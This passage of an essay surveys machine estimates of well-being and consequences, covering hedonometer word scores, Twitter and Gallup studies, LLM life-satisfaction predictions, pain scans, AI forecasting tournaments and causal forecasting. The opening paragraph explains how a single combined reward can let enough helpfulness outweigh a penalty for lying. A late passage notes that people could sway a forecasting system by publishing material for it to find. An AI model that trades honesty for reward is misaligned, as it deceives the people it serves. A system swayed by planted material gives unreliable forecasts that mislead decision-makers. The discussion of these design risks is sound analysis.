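The reply refutes Roff's main claim but not a narrower one. Combining everything into a single number sets exchange rates, as the Utilibot's rewards did, whether or not the designer thought about them. If a helpful answer adds 1 and a lie subtracts 50, a lie that makes 51 helpful answers possible raises the total. Roff points out that using several objectives doesn't avoid this, because the system still needs a principled way to choose between them, just as people need one for Ross's duties. A designer who wants no amount of helpfulness to justify a lie can prohibit lying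 separately instead of assigning it a penalty, and Roff recommends that researchers consider such constraints.

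## Machine estimates of well-being and of consequences, up to 2026

Jeremy's user had to estimate how an act would make each person feel and how likely that was. Scores learned from comparisons provide neither estimate. Other researchers have tried to produce each estimate by machine. They infer people's feelings from their writing, circumstances or brain activity, and use language models to forecast events and the results of experiments.

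### Averaging the happiness of words

Dodds, Harris and colleagues (2011), in *Temporal patterns of happiness and information in a global social network*, described a "hedonometer" for text, a name only one letter away from that of Edgeworth's imaginary instrument. It works like this:

1. The researchers took the 5,000 most frequent words from each of four sources (Twitter, Google Books, song lyrics and the New York Times), which gave them 10,222 different words.
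2. Fifty people rated each word from 1 (sad) to 9 (happy), according to how it made them feel.
3. A program counts the rated words in a text and averages their ratings.

The score of a text T is h(T) = Σᵢ hᵢfᵢ / Σᵢ fᵢ, where hᵢ is the average rating of word i and fᵢ is the number of times the word occurs in T.

Suppose a post reads "The reunion had laughter". The ratings are 4.98 for "the", 6.96 for "reunion", 4.74 for "had" and 8.50 for "laughter", so the post scores their average, 6.30. Common neutral words pull every text's score towards 5, so Dodds and colleagues leave out words rated close to 5. If they drop everything within one point of 5, only "reunion" and "laughter" remain and the post scores 7.73. Putting "never" before "had" would reverse the meaning, but the program would at most include one more word in the average.

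"Temporal Patterns of Happiness and Information in a Global Social Network: Hedonometrics and Twitter" (2011) estimated happiness by averaging the happiness ratings of words in a sample of 46 billion words from 63 million Twitter users. The average counts a word every time it occurs, so someone who writes ten times as much as another user has ten times the weight. A utilitarian sum is supposed to weight people equally.

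The word ratings are reliable. They agreed closely with ratings by students in Florida in an earlier study, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But this agreement doesn't show that people who write happy words such as "laughter" are happy.

### When "love" is a bad sign

*Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared over a billion tweets with 1.73 million answers to Gallup surveys across 1,208 American counties. Scores based on the hedonometer's word ratings had a correlation of −0.27 with life satisfaction, so counties whose tweets scored as happier were, on average, less satisfied.

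A few very common words caused much of the error. People wrote "lol", "love" and "good" more often in counties with lower incomes and lower well-being. Removing 15 misleading words changed the estimates' correlation with reported happiness from −0.07 to 0.16, which is weak but in the expected direction.

Models trained directly on the Gallup figures did much better, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.64. However, an index of income and education alone had a correlation of 0.59 with life satisfaction, and most of the links between language and well-being became much weaker once the researchers controlled for both. A government that already has income and education data might learn little more about well-being from its citizens' posts.

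The results were also weaker for individuals. Among 2,321 Facebook users, the correlations were below 0.25, so language accounted for at most about 6% of the variation in their answers. That may be useful for comparing large groups, but it is nearly useless for judging how one person felt at a particular time.

### Predicting how satisfied someone will say they are

Language models can also estimate well-being from a description of a person. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested four models using survey data on 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models predicted a person's life satisfaction from facts such as income, health, education and country. Their predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression, though the regression had the advantage of being fitted to other answers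 from the same survey.

The errors were largest for the least satisfied people, whom a utilitarian has most reason to identify. The models also gave too much weight to education and too little to income and to how free people felt. After adjustment for individual circumstances, actual satisfaction in other countries ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, but the models mostly predicted differences of no more than half a point.

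Each step up the income ladder raised life satisfaction more in less developed countries than elsewhere, but the models predicted nearly the same increase everywhere. For example, a charity might be able to move one person up a step for the same cost in either of two countries, where the step adds 0.3 points of life satisfaction in the poorer country and 0.1 in the richer. A model that predicts 0.2 in both would rate the two options equally, although the money would do three times as much good in the poorer country.

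These were small models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. A further experiment suggests why wording distorted their predictions. The researchers gave the models made-up findings that one fantastic experience raised life satisfaction and another lowered it. The experiences involved things such as unicorn voices and dinosaur companions. When descriptions were worded between the two, the predictions of three of the four models changed gradually from one to the other, as if similar wording had to mean similar life satisfaction.

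More information about each person improves prediction. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes an earlier project that built simulations of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations reproduced their survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. At that rate, if a person repeated 80% of their own answers, their simulation would get about 68% right.

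### Pain in a brain scanner

In 2013 the neuroscientist Tor Wager and colleagues used brain scans to find a pattern of activity that tracked how much pain people reported when a device heated their skin. When they tested the pattern on 33 new people, it correctly identified 93% of the cases of painful heat and 93% of the cases of harmless warmth. In a separate group, an opioid painkiller weakened the pattern's response.

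Using brain scans to tell pain from warmth is easier than using them to tell whether one person's pain is worse than another's. In 2022 Marie-Eve Hoeppli, Robert Coghill and colleagues scanned 101 people whose ratings of the same heat varied widely. Each person's brain activity changed with small changes in the heat applied, but the researchers found no activity that explained why one person rated the same heat higher than another.

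When the scans and the reports disagreed, Hoeppli and her co-authors trusted the reports. They thought it more likely that the scans were missing something than that everybody felt much the same and used the scale differently, because people who gave higher ratings also responded to small changes in heat in a way that fitted greater sensitivity.

### Whose scale the machine uses

In all of this work, researchers fit a system to numbers that people have reported, then judge it by how well it predicts more of them. The system therefore has the scale of those reports built into it. The hedonometer's raters scored words rather than their own lives, and its estimates were wrong when Jaidka and colleagues compared them with people's reports about their lives.

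Suppose a model predicts well-being ratings without error, and Omar, who dislikes making a fuss, says 6 when he feels as good as Ruth does when she says 8. The model predicts 6 for him and 8 for her, so a sum of its predictions undervalues Omar's evening by two of Ruth's points. Stretching the scale, as Bond and Lang did, would not expose the problem either, because the researchers could retrain the model on the stretched numbers and it would predict those without error too.

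The model doesn't have to reproduce every fault in people's answers. Ruth may give a lower answer because it is raining when the survey arrives, but a model fitted to thousands of people can average out such accidents, so its estimate of her usual mood could be better than any single answer she gives. Some outside checks, such as the painkiller's effect on the scans and the finding that people who rate their jobs badly are more likely to leave, also make it hard to dismiss the reports as noise, although they don't show how many of Omar's points equal one of Ruth's.

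A machine can make people's well-being look comparable by scoring everyone the same way. If Ruth and Omar write the same sentence, the hedonometer gives them the same score. This assumes Bain's rule that the same outward signs indicate the same feelings, and no amount of training data of this kind can test that rule.

### Forecasting tournaments

Progress on predicting events has been faster, and it is easier to check because each event either happens or doesn't. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.09, and lower scores are better. In 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model scored 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters,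 people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

In February 2026 Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, still rated its professional forecasters above AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Its developer had spent less than 150 hours on it. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, who forecast outcomes such as the price of crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak.

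Both results have limitations. The cup's human entrants may not be the best in the world. The benchmark relies on forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024, which Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls a frozen baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the institute lists the same caveat and planned a new round for the autumn. On some questions, the benchmark also gives entrants the current prediction-market price. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, examined 527 forecasters and found none that reliably beat that price, so copying it would have been a strong strategy.

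Wilson (2026) published a more direct comparison in December, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Ten Metaculus professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce. The bots had trailed by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The two sides are now close on questions of this kind, although four professionals still finished above every individual bot.

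### Predicting what experiments will find

Randomised experiments come closer than oil price forecasts to showing what good an act would do, because they compare people who received a treatment with similar people who did not. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, used GPT-4 to forecast the results of a large behavioural study. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

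Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to simulate Americans taking part in 70 survey experiments, and the simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. Outside surveys, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, reported 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, with more errors on those involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. A utilitarian needs to predict interactions too, because a policy that helps on average may harm some people.

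Even when simulated participants reproduce the spread of real people's answers, they may react to a treatment differently than real people would. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this distinction in its title.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models researchers' published plans for economic studies, nearly all of them randomised, and asked them directly for the size of the effects. She used only studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. The latest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. That simple rule does fairly well because most treatments have little effect.

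The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models that Vivalt tested, the 80% ranges contained between 75% and 83% of the results. She couldn't entirely rule out that some results had leaked into the training data, but the models still beat the crude rule when she removed the papers whose results they had forecast best. Well-documented studies may also be the easiest to forecast.

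Whether a median error of 0.053 standard deviations is small enough depends on the decision. For example, the scheme that finds companions for lonely people has to raise their life satisfaction by about 0.23 points to cover its cost at the Treasury's recommended price per WELLBY. If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points, the median error is about 0.11 points. A forecast gain of 0.5 points would be reassuring, but a forecast of 0.3 would leave real doubt about whether the scheme would cover its cost. Either forecast would probably still help an official who had no trial to consult.

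### From an event to the effect of an act

Most questions in forecasting tournaments are about whether something will happen. A utilitarian needs to know what will happen if somebody does one thing instead of another, and even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead about the effect of that choice.

Suppose a town has good and bad budget years equally often. The council closes a library in 80% of bad years and 20% of good ones. Unemployment rises in 60% of bad years and 20% of good ones, whether or not the library closes. A perfect forecaster would give a 52% chance of rising unemployment if the council closes the library and 28% if it doesn't. These figures differ only because a closure is a sign of a bad year, so the difference gives the council no good reason to keep the library open.

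Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. A system can try to isolate causes by holding other facts fixed, such as the state of the budget. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel but manageable for a machine. The method works only if the list includes the facts that matter. Researchers plan to test causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

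Vivalt's results suggest that machines can forecast some causal effects, since randomised trials measure such effects. But trials measure only the outcomes researchers chose, usually over a few years, while a utilitarian sum has no time limit. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a forecasting system took five minutes to estimate a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would be halved by 2040. Nobody can score that answer until 2040, and a single result would be little evidence of whether 7% was right. Success in the cup, which covers four months, is weak evidence about forecasts of effects decades away, and no evidence about forecasts of the remote effects that worried Moore and Lenman.

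### Using the estimates

Enthusiasts can point out that a good measurement is seldom available in place of a machine's estimate. *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness with social media text* lists the drawbacks of representative surveys: few people respond, the questions feel intrusive, the cost is high, and nobody can run them continuously. Machine forecasts have also become cheap. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one AI company's costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At a penny per estimate, a table of 50,000 values, too many for any user of Jeremy to supply, would cost £500.

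Machines could also estimate well-being for a single person. A system that tracked someone for a year, with her agreement, might learn that late dinners spoil her Mondays, which she forgets every time. It would compare her only with herself, so it wouldn't need a common scale for her feelings and someone else's. This may be the most promising use of the technology for people deciding how to spend their own time.

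The estimates are easiest to check where surveys already exist, which is also where they are least needed. Jaidka and colleagues could discover that the hedonometer ranked counties the wrong way round only because Gallup had already surveyed those counties. The same mistake would go unnoticed in a country with no surveys, and the language models made their largest errors in poorer countries with less internet access.

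People will also try to influence the scores. If a council builds parks where posts sound saddest, residents have a reason to write sad posts, and officials whose pay depends on the score have a reason to encourage cheerful ones. The same incentives apply to a learned score as to a word list, once people find out what raises or lowers it. Someone who wants a project approved can similarly try to influence a forecast by publishing material for the forecasting system to find.

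Estimating each person's well-being continuously requires continuous collection of personal data. An employer could use a mood score to lighten someone's workload, or to identify the staff most likely to resign or complain. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't cover inferring emotions from ordinary written text. A utilitarian calculation should count unease at being watched as a pain, but employees who feel it may write more cheerful messages, which the system would record as an improvement.
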